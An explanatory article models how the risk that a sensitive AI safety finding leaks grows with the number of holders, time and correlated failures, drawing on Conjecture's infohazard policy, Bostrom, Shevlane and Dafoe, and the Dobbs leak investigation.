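# How the number of people who know a sensitive AI safety finding affects the risk that it leaks

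## What a sensitive safety finding is, and what counts as a leak

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or goals their makers did not intend. Some of its results would cause harm if they spread. Researchers who have such a result still need colleagues to check and use it, but every colleague they tell is another person through whom it can get out.

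Suppose a team of four develops an alignment method, a way of training a model to do what its developers intend. The method works, but while testing it, the team notices that it also makes training cheaper, so the same computing budget buys a more capable model. Releasing the method openly would help every developer, whether or not they care about alignment. The four would like a specialist from another group to check the result and a second laboratory to replicate it, so they have to decide whom to tell.

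The case is invented, but at least one organisation has planned for cases like it. The *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, an alignment company, treats it as certain that some staff will end up in this position, because alignment work can produce insights into making AI systems more capable.

### Infohazards and findings

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Writers on AI safety usually shorten the term to "infohazard" and use it for the information itself, meaning true information whose spread can cause harm. Conjecture noted that the term is also used for information that harms whoever hears it. That usage doesn't apply to the team of four, because knowing a cheap way to train models doesn't harm them.

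Bostrom sorted these hazards in two ways. One is by effect, with categories that include adversaries, damaged markets, spoiled surprises and faulty computer systems. Two types of hazard in this list cover most of what worries safety researchers. In an enemy hazard, an opponent becomes more dangerous by learning something. In a development hazard, progress in a field gives people new capabilities with bad consequences, whether or not there is a particular opponent.

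The other sorting goes by how the information passes from one person to another, and it matters more for secrecy. A data hazard lies in the specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no specifics: the thought of using fission to make a bomb may be all that a well-prepared developer requires. With an attention hazard, the information is already public and the harm comes from pointing at it. Nonlinear, an incubator that compiled summaries of writing on infohazards, gives the example of poisoned Tylenol capsules, a crime that was feasible for years and then happened repeatedly once it had publicity. (Bostrom's remaining modes concern imitated examples, what a message reveals about its sender, and vivid wording.)

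A sensitive safety finding is a result of AI safety research whose spread could cause harm. One example is a working attack on a model's safeguards, meaning a prompt or procedure that makes the model answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. This is mostly a data hazard, since the attack often depends on its exact wording. Another example is the result of a dangerous-capability test. If evaluators find that a model can break into well-defended computer networks, an attacker who learns this knows which model is worth stealing or misusing, even though the result alone includes no instructions. The team's training insight is both an idea hazard and a development hazard.

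Deciding which findings count as sensitive takes judgement. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that alignment methods can be deliberately misused, though it rejects the conclusion that the research should stop. If the warning is right, much of the field's research could do some harm, and the useful question about a given result is how much harm its spread would cause. Organisations also draw the line in different places. Conjecture's policy covers only information that speeds up AI capabilities, so it would restrict the cheaper training method but not the attack on safeguards. Its drafters admitted that some infohazards do little harm if they leak, that others do a lot, and that people usually can't tell in advance which is which.

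### Why an idea is harder to guard than a file

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a work on AI and national security, names model weights and research ideas as two core kinds of sensitive information in AI. It describes weights as the product of long training on vast computing resources. Weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever has them can run and modify it. Because weights are stored in files, a developer can keep them on a few secured servers, log every access and watch for large transfers.

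*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the techniques and know-how behind better AI systems are scattered across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen is enough to convey some of them. The full report, published by the research organisation RAND, argues that practical steps can cut the risk substantially. It covers insights that improve AI systems, and the team's training method is one of these. The point about how easily insights are conveyed also applies to other findings, and more strongly the shorter they are. A long attack procedure may be hard to memorise, but the result of a capability test fits in one sentence.

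Conjecture reached a similar view for practical reasons. It notes in its policy that whole code repositories are easier to seal off than individual files, and that ideas are very hard to keep track of, so it tries to tie each secret idea to a project or repository. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges that security for algorithmic secrets is probably more neglected than security for weights, and it lists how anyone could limit the spread of such a secret after its release as an open research question.

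According to Nonlinear's summaries, disclosing a secret is much easier than making it secret again. The same is true of model weights, whose public release *Superintelligence Strategy* describes as irreversible. So the main difference between files and ideas is that a guard has more chances to stop a file from leaving and to notice that it has left.

### Holders

A holder is a person who knows the finding or can open the material that contains it. Most of the later arguments depend on the number of holders, written *n*.

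The definition includes both people who know the method and people who could look it up. The four researchers know it. The administrator of the server where they keep their notes may never have read them but could, as could any employee whose permissions extend to code unrelated to their own work. People who have access but haven't looked can't reveal the method in conversation. They can still leak it, because an intruder who takes over the administrator's account gets the notes whether or not the administrator has read them.

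So *n* can exceed the number of names on the access list, the written list of people allowed to know. If the list names four people, but the team stores its notes in a folder that those four and fifty-six other employees can open (the numbers are illustrative), then *n* is sixty. Restricting the folder to those four brings *n* back down to four only if nobody else has read the notes. Anyone who has read them still counts. Conjecture's policy accounts for such people. When the company reclassifies a project as secret, it keeps a separate list of those who know about the project but won't continue on it.

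### Accident, choice and theft

A leak happens when the finding reaches someone its access rule excludes. The holder may have disclosed it by mistake or on purpose, or a thief may have gained access to it through the holder.

Accidental leaks can have simple causes. In March 2026, the AI developer Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished items in a publicly searchable data store, including a draft blog post about a model called Claude Mythos. In *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, Nolan (2026) traced the exposure to a content management system that made every upload public unless the user changed a setting. Anthropic attributed it to human error. Conjecture's staff guidance covers smaller accidents, such as sharing a document whose editing history still contains a deleted paragraph.

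Leaks by choice range from protest to gossip. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers employees who would release a model's weights because they believe in unrestricted access to technology. Conjecture writes more about the temptation to confide in a romantic partner. A researcher who sends a restricted result to an outside colleague because they are convinced the colleague should have it has also leaked by choice, even if the reason is defensible.

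In theft through a holder, an outsider gets the finding through someone entitled to have it. The outsider may hijack the holder's account or pressure the holder in person. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the hypothetical example of an employee who revisits an adversarial country, where officials demand research ideas before letting the employee leave. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, listed cyber intrusions and insider threats among the ways Chinese companies could obtain American firms' algorithmic secrets. Toner also called it a mistake to assume that Chinese advances rest solely on theft. The same caution applies to detecting leaks, because a rival that starts using the team's cheaper training method may have stolen it or thought of it independently, and outside observers can't tell which.

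### Partial leaks

A partial leak reveals only that a result exists, or its general drift. The Mythos draft, for example, revealed the model's name, that its training was complete, and Anthropic's assessment that it was far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities, but the model itself did not leak. Days later, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026), the company accidentally released the source code of its programming tool Claude Code, which was a leak of the content itself.

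A partial leak can still do much of the damage. Bostrom observed that merely showing something is possible makes others more likely to try to replicate it and to succeed. Conjecture's policy accounts for this. Of its five examples of presumptive infohazards, three are leaks of content: code, a technique, or a theory that leads to techniques for faster training. The other two are letting outsiders know that Conjecture has used a published technique, and letting them know that it is only interested in using one. If a competitor heard that the team of four "found a cheaper way to train while working on alignment," it would learn that the search is worth funding and roughly where to begin.

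A sentence that reveals only that a finding exists counts as a leak if the access rule covers the finding's existence. Proposals differ on whether it should. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, wants a public log entry for every restriction, naming the categories of withheld material and the committee members who signed, so that outsiders can contest the decision. Conjecture tells staff to avoid hinting that a secret exists, but to admit to following an infohazard policy if someone asks directly. One reason for this caution, given by Bostrom, is that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. Navaie holds that publishing the existence and basic rationale of a restriction does not defeat it. That seems right for data hazards, where the danger is in the details, but much less certain for idea hazards, where a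 well-chosen category label might give away much of the idea.

### Authorised release, and leaks that do good

Publishing a finding or sharing it with a new holder is not a leak if the access rule permits it. Navaie's proposal sets out four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, controlled access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. When a vetted tester learns of an attack on safeguards through controlled access, *n* rises by one but nothing has leaked. The tester would leak the attack by posting it on a forum.

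A disclosure counts as a leak if it broke a rule, whether or not it left anyone worse off. Bostrom accepted that information can enable people to do justified harm, as when the police learn where a criminal is hiding, and he did not count that as a risk. A leak can also correct secrecy that served the people keeping the secret better than it served the public. One essay in Nonlinear's collection argues that secret projects lose outside criticism and become easier to corrupt, though Nonlinear's annotator complains that the essay offers no examples. The Mythos leak was partly of this kind, because the public learned earlier than the company had planned that the company believed its unreleased model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Both defenders and attackers got an early warning, and Nolan's reporting does not establish which group made more use of it.

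### When disclosure favours defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) developed a way to think about that last question in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. In 2019, OpenAI had held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2. Critics had replied with arguments from computer security, where researchers normally publish a software flaw once the vendor has had time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether those arguments also apply to AI.

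On the attackers' side, they ask whether an attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether the attacker can understand and apply it. Publication most helps people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who could use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Who benefits also depends on what is released. A scientific insight mostly helps skilled groups, ready-made code helps less skilled ones, and trained weights help those who can't afford the training run. They reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, and tell researchers to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow.

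The same considerations apply to defenders, but a defender also needs a remedy. So the balance depends on how many people will work on a fix once they know of the problem, whether a fix exists, and how hard it is to put in place everywhere. Software does well on all three, since programmers can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates distribute it. Locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace master-keyed systems by hand across the world. Nuclear engineering does even worse, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help defenders build a bunker.

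Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the weaknesses exploited using much AI research are, like those in locks, harder to fix than software flaws. AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, for example, and nobody can patch the habit of recognising people by their voices. Detection is of limited help because attackers can train their systems to evade the detector. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than in computer security. They argue from the general features of fields rather than a count of cases, and they leave out the other benefits of open science, which could outweigh a loss of security.

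The framework gives different answers for the three examples. An attack on a model that runs only on its developer's servers resembles a software flaw, because the developer can change the system in one place. If a fix exists, it makes sense to tell the developer first and the public later. The same attack on a model whose weights people have already downloaded is closer to the master key. A dangerous-capability result favours defenders when they can act on the warning. This was the reasoning in the Mythos draft, where Anthropic planned to give selected organisations early access so that they could strengthen their code.

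The cheaper training method is the worst case under this framework, because no patch exists against a competitor's lower costs. The framework may understate the danger, since Shevlane and Dafoe consider deliberate misuse but not the wider instability that can follow when a technology spreads. They note that researchers can vary what they release and to whom, and can share some knowledge only with other scientists. If the team can describe the alignment benefit without the part that saves money, it can publish the benefit and restrict the rest. If it can't separate the two, it has to choose whom to tell.

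## How leak probability grows with the number of people

When the team of four tells an outside specialist about its cheaper training method, *n* goes from four to five. How much this adds to the chance of a leak depends on the per-person leak probability, *p*, the chance that one holder leaks the finding over a stated period, such as a year. If *p* is 5% a year (an illustrative figure), each holder has a 95% chance of not leaking the finding that year.

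### From one holder to many

The finding stays secret only if every holder keeps it. Engineers call this kind of arrangement a series system. TU Delft's *System Reliability*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, compares it to a chain, which breaks if any link fails. A chain can fail in many ways, since one link may break, or several, or all of them, but it can hold in only one way. So the easy route is to work out the chance that everything holds and subtract it from one. For a secret, this takes four steps:

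1. One holder keeps the finding with probability 1 − p.
2. Two holders both keep it with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), or (1 − p)^2.
3. All n holders keep it with probability (1 − p)^n.
4. At least one of them leaks it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With the illustrative *p* of 5%, the chance of a leak within the year is 18.5% if only the four researchers know and 22.6% if they tell the specialist.

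Using a single *p* assumes that all holders are equally likely to leak, whether they are careful researchers, careless ones or server administrators. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes independence, meaning that whether one holder leaks does not affect the chance that another does. If holders tend to leak in the same circumstances, the formula overestimates the probability of a leak, because the leaks are concentrated in fewer cases. TU Delft makes the same point about parts that fail together.

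The chain comparison also implies that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. Grimes (2016) made the same assumption in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* when he used a similar formula to estimate how long large conspiracies could stay hidden. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that leaks often change nothing. A technician at the telephone company AT&T made allegations about the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance in 2006, and two of the agency's own employees also came forward, but the surveillance became an acknowledged fact only in 2013, when Edward Snowden exposed it, because he had proof.

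This objection is weaker for most safety findings. The public has to believe a whistleblower, but someone who receives a working attack on a model's safeguards can try it. The objection applies more to capability test results, which outsiders may not believe. Hagen also points out that a secret told to a friend or relative may go no further. Conjecture still tries to keep infohazards even from people who couldn't understand or use them, because every person who hears one gives it more opportunities to spread.

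### Thirty people

Conjecture used this calculation in its 2022 policy to explain why trust "does not scale". It gave the chance that thirty people would all keep the company's secrets if each did so with probability 99%, 95% or 90%. The table adds the chance of a leak and the group size at which a leak becomes more likely than not.

| Chance that one person keeps the secrets | Chance that all 30 do | Chance of a leak | Smallest group in which a leak is more likely than not |
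|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 26% | 69 people |
| 95% | 21% | 79% | 14 people |
| 90% | 4% | 96% | 7 people |

The three starting percentages are assumptions, not measurements. They refer to the chance that a person keeps every infohazard secret they know at the company, rather than just one finding, and Conjecture did not specify a time period for them.

Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with everyone in the company will leak. With thirty people, a leak is nearly certain if each person is 90% reliable and likely at 95%, but at 99% there is about a three in four chance that nothing leaks. The conclusion therefore depends on how reliable each person is, which the company had to guess. It would be hard to tell a 99% reliable colleague from a 95% reliable one by working with them.

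The last column gives the smallest *n* for which (1 − p)^n is below one half. Dividing 70 by *p* in per cent gives quick estimates of 70, 14 and 7.

The formula can also show how reliable each holder must be to keep the total risk tolerable. For a total leak probability of 10% (again an illustrative target), *p* can be at most 2.6% for each of four holders, or 0.35% for each of thirty.

### When multiplying n by p is good enough

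When the chance of a leak is small, it is roughly the number of people multiplied by each person's chance of leaking. For ten people with an assumed 1% chance each, this gives 10%, while the exact formula gives 9.6%.

The product *np* is the expected number of leakers. It is higher than the probability of a leak because if two people leak the secret, that counts as two leakers but only one leak. When *np* is small, this rarely happens, so the two numbers are close. For thirty people at an assumed 5% each, *np* is 1.5, which can't be a probability. The exact leak probability is 79%. Even if the holders don't act independently, *np* is an upper limit on the leak probability, as long as the individual probabilities are right.

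The Noisy Channel's *the secret may be to keep fewer secrets* (2010), a blog post about leaks from companies, gives an example in which a company of 20,000 people has a 99% chance of a leak when *p* is slightly less than 1 in 4,000. With the same *p*, the chance is just under 20% for 900 people and 2% for 90. Multiplying *p* by the number of people gives almost the same answer for 90 people, a slightly high 21% or so for 900, and an impossible 460% for 20,000. This value of *p* is also assumed, but the example shows that a leak can be almost certain even when each person is more than 99.9% reliable.

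Since the result depends on *n* and *p* together, an error in the number of people who know a secret distorts the estimate as much as an error in how likely each of them is to leak it. To test the belief that the moon landings were a hoax, Grimes counted all 411,000 people employed at NASA's peak in 1965 as knowing the secret. Hagen replies that a hoax might have needed only a few hundred people who knew the truth. At Grimes's lowest estimate of *p*, about 4 in a million per year, the chance of a leak in the first year would be 81% with 411,000 people and less than 0.2% with 400.

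A laboratory could overestimate *n* by counting its total staff when only one team can open the material, or underestimate it by counting only the names on its access list.

### Adding time

A leak probability is only meaningful for a stated period. Conjecture noted that a secret is easier to keep for one month than for ten years. Suppose that each of thirty people has an illustrative 1% chance of leaking each year, and that these risks are independent. Five years makes 150 person-years, so the probability of a leak is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%. The probability is 2.5% over one month and 95% over ten years.

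Under these assumptions, the risk depends only on the total number of person-years. Ten people who hold a finding for fifteen years carry the same risk as thirty who hold it for five. Grimes calculated that, to keep the chance of exposure down to 5%, a conspiracy can include at most 1,257 people if it must last ten years and 628 if it must last twenty. Many more people can therefore know a secret at the same risk if it only has to be kept briefly. If researchers find an attack on a model's safeguards and the developer needs a month to fix it, there is about an 8% chance that a group of a hundred people, with the same illustrative yearly *p* of 1%, will leak it before the fix is ready.

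Leaks can happen at any moment, so it is often neater to work with a rate. Let λ (the Greek letter lambda) be the leak rate per person per year. Divide the year into k short intervals, in each of which a person leaks with probability λ/k. The person gets through the whole year with probability (1 − λ/k)^k. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−λ), which means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −λ. For n people over t years, the probability of a leak is

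1 − exp(−λnt)

With an illustrative λ of 0.01, thirty people and five years, this gives 77.7%, compared with 77.9% from the year-by-year calculation. The results differ slightly because a rate of 0.01 is not quite the same as a yearly probability of 1%. The exact conversion is λ = −ln(1 − *p*), where ln is the natural logarithm, so a *p* of 1% gives a λ of 0.01005.

This form requires a constant rate. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) describes the process as memoryless, which means that a secret that has lasted five years is as likely to leak in its sixth year as it was in its first. This assumption is convenient but doubtful. Conjecture lists long-running secret projects among the factors that make a leak more likely, which suggests that the rate rises as people tire of keeping quiet. The rate could also fall if people forget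 the details or lose interest.

Grimes used a slightly different formula, which underestimates the risk for large conspiracies under his own assumptions. He calculated the chance that at least one of *n* people leaks in a year, 1 − (1 − p)^n, and then treated that probability as the group's yearly rate of leaks. This caps the rate at one leak per year, but several members of a large group may leak in the same year. As a result, his formula never puts the chance of a leak in the first year above 63%, even if a million people know. For thirty people over five years at the illustrative 1%, it gives 73% instead of 78%. Correcting the formula would strengthen his conclusion that large conspiracies tend to fail.

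### When the group changes

Person-years can be summed even when a group changes size, as most do. If only the team of four knows the method for the first two years, and twenty more people also know it for the next three, the total is 80 person-years. At an illustrative 1% per person per year, the chance of a leak is 55%.

The total can never go down, and neither can the probability that a leak has happened by a given date. Grimes originally got this wrong. For a group whose members gradually die, he drew a curve in which the chance of exposure rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out the error in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, gave a general formula that adds up the risk as the group changes, and the corrected curves only rise. The mistake did not affect his results for groups of constant size.

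Taking someone off the access list can't undo the risk they have already added. It slows the growth of the risk only if they never read the notes.

### What one more person adds

The marginal risk is the amount by which one more holder raises the probability of a leak. To find it, subtract the leak probability for n people from the leak probability for n + 1:

[1 − (1 − p)^(n+1)] − [1 − (1 − p)^n] = p(1 − p)^n

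A newcomer changes whether the finding leaks only if they leak it (probability *p*) and none of the *n* existing holders would have (probability (1 − *p*)^*n*). The next table uses an illustrative *p* of 5%.

| Holders, including the newest | Chance of a leak | Percentage points added by the newest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.00 |
| 2 | 9.75% | 4.75 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 4.07 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 3.15 |
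| 31 | 79.6% | 1.07 |
| 60 | 95.4% | 0.24 |

Each person has a 5% chance of leaking the finding, but the second person adds 4.75 percentage points to the overall probability of a leak, while the thirty-first adds only about 1.1. The thirty-first adds less because the finding would probably leak anyway, as there is only a 21% chance that the other thirty all keep it secret.

Each new person adds less risk than the one before, and the sixtieth adds only a quarter of a percentage point. A project leader who looked only at this marginal risk could therefore justify admitting almost anyone, even though the total risk keeps growing. Any of thirty-one holders could be counted as the last to join, the one who adds 1.1 points, so none of them looks worth removing when judged one at a time. But a group of ten would have half the leak probability of a group of thirty-one, 40% instead of 80%.

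Adding a person can also make a leak happen sooner, and the marginal risk doesn't include the harm this does. With a constant rate, the average wait until the first leak is 1/(λn) years. At an illustrative λ of 0.01, that is 25 years for the four researchers, 3.3 years for a group of thirty and 1.7 years for a group of sixty. Over ten years, a leak is very likely with either of the larger groups, at 95% for thirty people and 99.8% for sixty. But if the finding is a flaw that takes two or three years to fix, the group of thirty still has a reasonable chance of keeping it secret until then, while the group of sixty probably doesn't.

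## Why people are not equal and independent risks

The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* assumes that everyone who knows the finding is equally likely to leak it, independently of the others. Neither assumption holds in real research groups, and the resulting errors can make the estimated risk too high or too low.

### The most trusted people come first

If holders differ, each needs their own leak probability. The chance of a leak is then

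1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pn)

where p1 belongs to the first holder, p2 to the second, and so on.

Suppose the team of four shares its training method until thirty people know it, starting with those it trusts most. In the table, the first five people to know it each have a 1% chance of leaking it within the year, the next ten each have a 3% chance, and the last fifteen each have an 8% chance. These figures are illustrative.

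| Newest holder | Their own chance of leaking | Chance of a leak once they have joined | Percentage points they add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 5th | 1% | 4.9% | 1.0 |
| 6th | 3% | 7.8% | 2.9 |
| 15th | 3% | 29.9% | 2.2 |
| 16th | 8% | 35.5% | 5.6 |
| 30th | 8% | 79.9% | 1.7 |

When everyone had the same *p*, each new holder added less risk than the one before. Here, the sixteenth holder adds almost six times as much risk as the first.

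The average *p* across the thirty is 5.2%. Putting that average into the simple formula gives 79.6%, which is very close to the risk for the full group, though always slightly low when holders differ. For the first five people, however, it gives 23% instead of 4.9%. The average is good enough for estimating the risk of a complete list, but it is a poor guide to when to stop adding people. It also doesn't show which holders add most of the risk. Removing the fifteen least reliable holders would lower the risk to 30%, while removing the other fifteen would lower it only to 71%.

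All this assumes that the team can rank people by reliability. The company Conjecture doubted that it could do this for its own staff. It acknowledged that it couldn't be perfectly selective in hiring, and it didn't expect people who would be bad at keeping secrets to warn it, since most people predict their own behaviour poorly. Teams also choose people for their skills, and the specialist best able to check a result may be someone they hardly know.

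### What makes a person more likely to leak

A person's *p* depends partly on what the secret is. In *Morality, Punishment, and Revealing Other People’s Secrets*, Salerno and Slepian (2022) analysed the answers of 141 people who imagined a remorseful friend asking them to keep a secret. When the secret was something the participant would consider morally wrong, 33.8% said they would tell at least one person, compared with 14.3% when it wasn't. The researchers found the same pattern with real secrets and attribute it to moral outrage and the wish to punish.

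Punishing a friend is very different from leaking a research result. Still, two employees who read the same capability test can have different values of *p* if one thinks the company is handling the danger responsibly and the other thinks it is hiding the danger from the public.

Conjecture's policy lists several circumstances that make a leak more likely:

- the person's main project is secret
- the secret project has been running for a long time
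- the project is particularly frightening, or frightening in a way that isn't obvious
- the person's trusted friends are outside the group that knows
- the person's personality and life circumstances add to the risk

Conjecture expected stressed or isolated people to breach secrecy more often, and it called emotional dynamics "just as real a factor" as the number of people who know. It had in mind its own staff, most of whom were young and many of whom had immigrated. They socialised mostly with colleagues, largely by talking about projects and ideas, and a secret project takes away much of that conversation.

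When the total risk is small, doubling everyone's *p* raises it about as much as doubling *n*. For example, ten people with a 2% chance each of leaking have an 18.3% chance of a leak between them, and twenty people with a 1% chance each have an 18.2% chance. So the claim holds if strain can double a person's *p*, but Conjecture offered no data on whether it does.

Research on secrecy supports part of the reasoning. *Secrets at work* (Slepian, Anicich and Halevy, 2024) found that organisational secrets create a social divide between employees who must keep them and those who need not. Columbia Business School, where Slepian teaches, reports that the paper covered five studies with more than 12,000 participants. Employees with secrets to keep reported more isolation and stress, but also more status and meaning, and the school also says that neither side outweighed the other in its effect on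 job satisfaction. *The benefits and burdens of keeping others' secrets* (Slepian and Greenaway, 2018) found that the more a confided secret overlapped with the listener's own social circle, the more the listener had to conceal it and the heavier the burden felt. This fits Conjecture's worry about friends on the outside. These findings make it plausible that secrecy strains people, but neither paper's findings concern leaks, so they don't show how often strained people talk.

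The desire for status may also be a risk. Bergman (2026) points out in *This article explains the secrecy paradox, but don't tell anyone!* that a secret raises its holder's standing only if other people know the holder has one, which gives the holder a reason to drop hints. Conjecture tried to remove that reason by telling staff that access to a secret did not indicate rank, and that a junior engineer might have access where a senior one did not.

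One of Conjecture's suggested remedies is to give a secret project a trusted confidant who knows the outline but not the technical details. Suppose that four researchers each have a 5% chance of leaking and the confidant has a 2% chance (all figures are illustrative). Adding the confidant makes a leak less likely overall if their presence lowers each researcher's chance below about 4.5%. If it falls to 4%, the chance of a leak drops from 18.5% to 16.8%, even though the group has grown from four people to five.

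### Failures that holders share

A finding can also get out without any holder doing anything. The four researchers keep their notes on a server, and an intruder who breaks into it gets the notes whether four people or forty can open them. The shared-failure probability, *c*, is the chance that someone breaches a common system or store of this kind and so exposes the finding however few people hold it. It enters the formula in four steps:

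1. The common store stays secure with probability 1 − c.
2. All n holders keep the finding with probability (1 − p)^n.
3. If the two are independent, both happen with probability (1 − c)(1 − p)^n.
4. The finding leaks with probability 1 − (1 − c)(1 − p)^n.

The next table uses an illustrative *p* of 1% and two illustrative values of *c*.

| Holders | Leak through people only | With c = 5% | With c = 2.5% |
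|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26.0% | 29.7% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

With *c* at 5%, cutting the number of people who know the finding from thirty to five lowers the risk from about 30% to 10%. Cutting it from five to one lowers the risk by less than four more points and leaves the remaining researcher with no colleague who could check the work. The risk is then still about 6%, mostly from the server, and shortening the list can't bring it below *c*.

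So the list is the first thing to work on for a group of thirty, and the server probably is for a group of three. The priority changes where *np* roughly equals *c*, which is at five people in this example.

Conjecture's calculation for thirty employees left out *c*, which suits the policy's purpose because the company wrote it mainly to prevent accidental leaks and left defence against spies to later policies. But shared failures can also be accidental. The misconfigured data store that exposed Anthropic's draft about Claude Mythos would have exposed it however few employees had read it. Conjecture did have one rule that lowers *c*, which was to share secrets by word of mouth where possible. This keeps them off the server, though the company conceded that writing makes coordination easier.

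An estimate of *c* should exclude risks already counted in *p*, such as theft through a holder when an attacker hijacks one researcher's account. The value of *c* may also depend partly on *n*, because a larger group tends to keep copies in more places.

Layoffs, a public scandal or a bitter dispute over safety would also raise everyone's *p* at once, even if they shared no server. Suppose that *p* is 0.5% in nine years out of ten and 5.5% in a crisis year (illustrative figures again), so that it averages 1%. For thirty holders, the chance of a leak is 14% in a quiet year and 82% in a crisis year. Averaged over both kinds of year, the chance is 21%, lower than the 26% that the simple formula gives for a steady 1%. The formula therefore overstates the average risk but badly understates the risk in a crisis year. An absence of leaks in quiet years is also weak evidence that a finding would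 stay secret in a crisis.

### People who are not on the list

Holders talk to people at home. If one of the four researchers describes the training method to a partner, that is already a leak. It may do no harm by itself, but the partner is now a holder too and can pass the method on.

To see how quickly this adds up, let *p* count only the disclosures that reach a rival or the public, and let *r* be the average number of further people whom each holder tells in confidence. With ten people on the list and an illustrative *r* of 0.3, the ten tell three others. Those three tell about one more (0.9 on average), who adds a further 0.27, and so on. The total approaches

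n / (1 − r) = 10 / 0.7 ≈ 14.3

If each person has a 1% chance of leaking the finding (*p*), the risk calculated for a list of ten people is 9.6%, but the real figure is about 13%. If each person tells an average of 0.5 new people (*r*), the expected number who know rises from ten to twenty. Once *r* reaches 1, each round of telling is on average at least as large as the last, so the expected total has no limit.

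Some modellers use a network instead of a single average. *Data Leak Aware Crowdsourcing in Social Network* (2013) assigns each link between two people a probability that data passes along it, then computes how likely the data is to reach people with no direct link to the source. If a researcher has a 20% chance of telling a partner, and the partner then has a 10% chance of telling a sibling at a rival laboratory (both figures are illustrative), that route carries a 2% risk, which the access list doesn't show. *Information-Sharing and Privacy in Social Networks* (2010) assumes that some gossip is unavoidable even between friends, so a sensible person deciding whether to confide in a friend also considers who that friend talks to.

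Salerno told ASU News (2022) that participants had revealed 30% of the secrets they knew about other people, and 26% of those someone close had confided to them directly. These were ordinary personal secrets, such as infidelity or unhappiness at work, and the percentages count secrets revealed, not people told, so they can't be used as *r*. Asking for discretion may not help much. Bergman cites earlier research finding that the words "Don't tell anyone, but" made listeners more likely to repeat what followed, because the warning made the information seem more valuable.

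On 2 May 2022, Politico published a draft of the US Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the case that ended the federal constitutional right to abortion. According to the *Statement of the Court Concerning the Leak Investigation* (2023), 82 employees had access to the draft in addition to the justices. Some of them admitted telling a spouse or partner about the opinion and the vote count. The law clerks' code of conduct expressly warned against this, but some staff believed the rules allowed them to confide in a spouse.

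With the nine justices, 91 people had authorised access. The true *n* also included the spouses and partners who knew, and anyone who could pick up a printed copy in an employee's home. The investigators did not establish that the leak came through any of these additional people, but they still count towards *n*.

Conjecture's advice on romantic partners is based on this problem of numbers. An employee may be right to trust their partner, but if everyone tells a partner for that reason, each project member has to trust people they have never met, based on the other members' judgement. Anyone who thinks their partner should know can ask the team to add the partner to the list of people who know, which at least keeps the list accurate.

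### Harder to trace in a crowd

Group size may also change *p*. If four people know a finding and it leaks, an investigator guessing at random has a one in four chance of naming the leaker. With 91 people, the chance is one in 91. Members of a larger group may therefore be more willing to leak, because they know they are less likely to be identified. For illustration, if *p* rose from 1% in a group of five to 2% in a group of eighty, the larger group's risk of a leak would be 80%, compared with 55% if *p* had stayed at 1%.

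This matters most where secrecy depends on punishment. Conjecture wrote that trust between organisations rested mostly on people knowing that a leaker's reputation would never recover, and it thought this threat was enough while the alignment field remained small. But the threat does not deter people who expect to stay anonymous.

The Dobbs inquiry shows how hard it can be to identify a leaker. Investigators held 126 formal interviews with 97 employees, all of whom denied disclosing the opinion. They also collected court-issued laptops and phones, reviewed call records and looked for fingerprints, but couldn't name anyone as the source, even by the standard of "more likely than not". Howe reported for SCOTUSblog that employees had to swear they weren't responsible, while the court's marshal spoke with the justices but did not ask them to do the same. In November 2026, more than four years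 after the leak, *DOJ launches criminal probe into Supreme Court* (Castro, 2026) reported that federal prosecutors had issued grand jury subpoenas to look for the source.

Poor record-keeping contributed to the failure, along with the number of people who had access (82). At least 34 employees had printed the draft, many of them more than once, and many printers kept only a short log of their own or almost none. The investigators criticised the Supreme Court both for giving too many people access and for being unable to track who handled the documents. A leak by one of ten people sharing an unlogged printer could also have been untraceable, and good records might have exposed one leaker among ninety. The case also doesn't establish that the size of the group emboldened anyone, since the investigators couldn't rule out a hack or a copy left in a public place.

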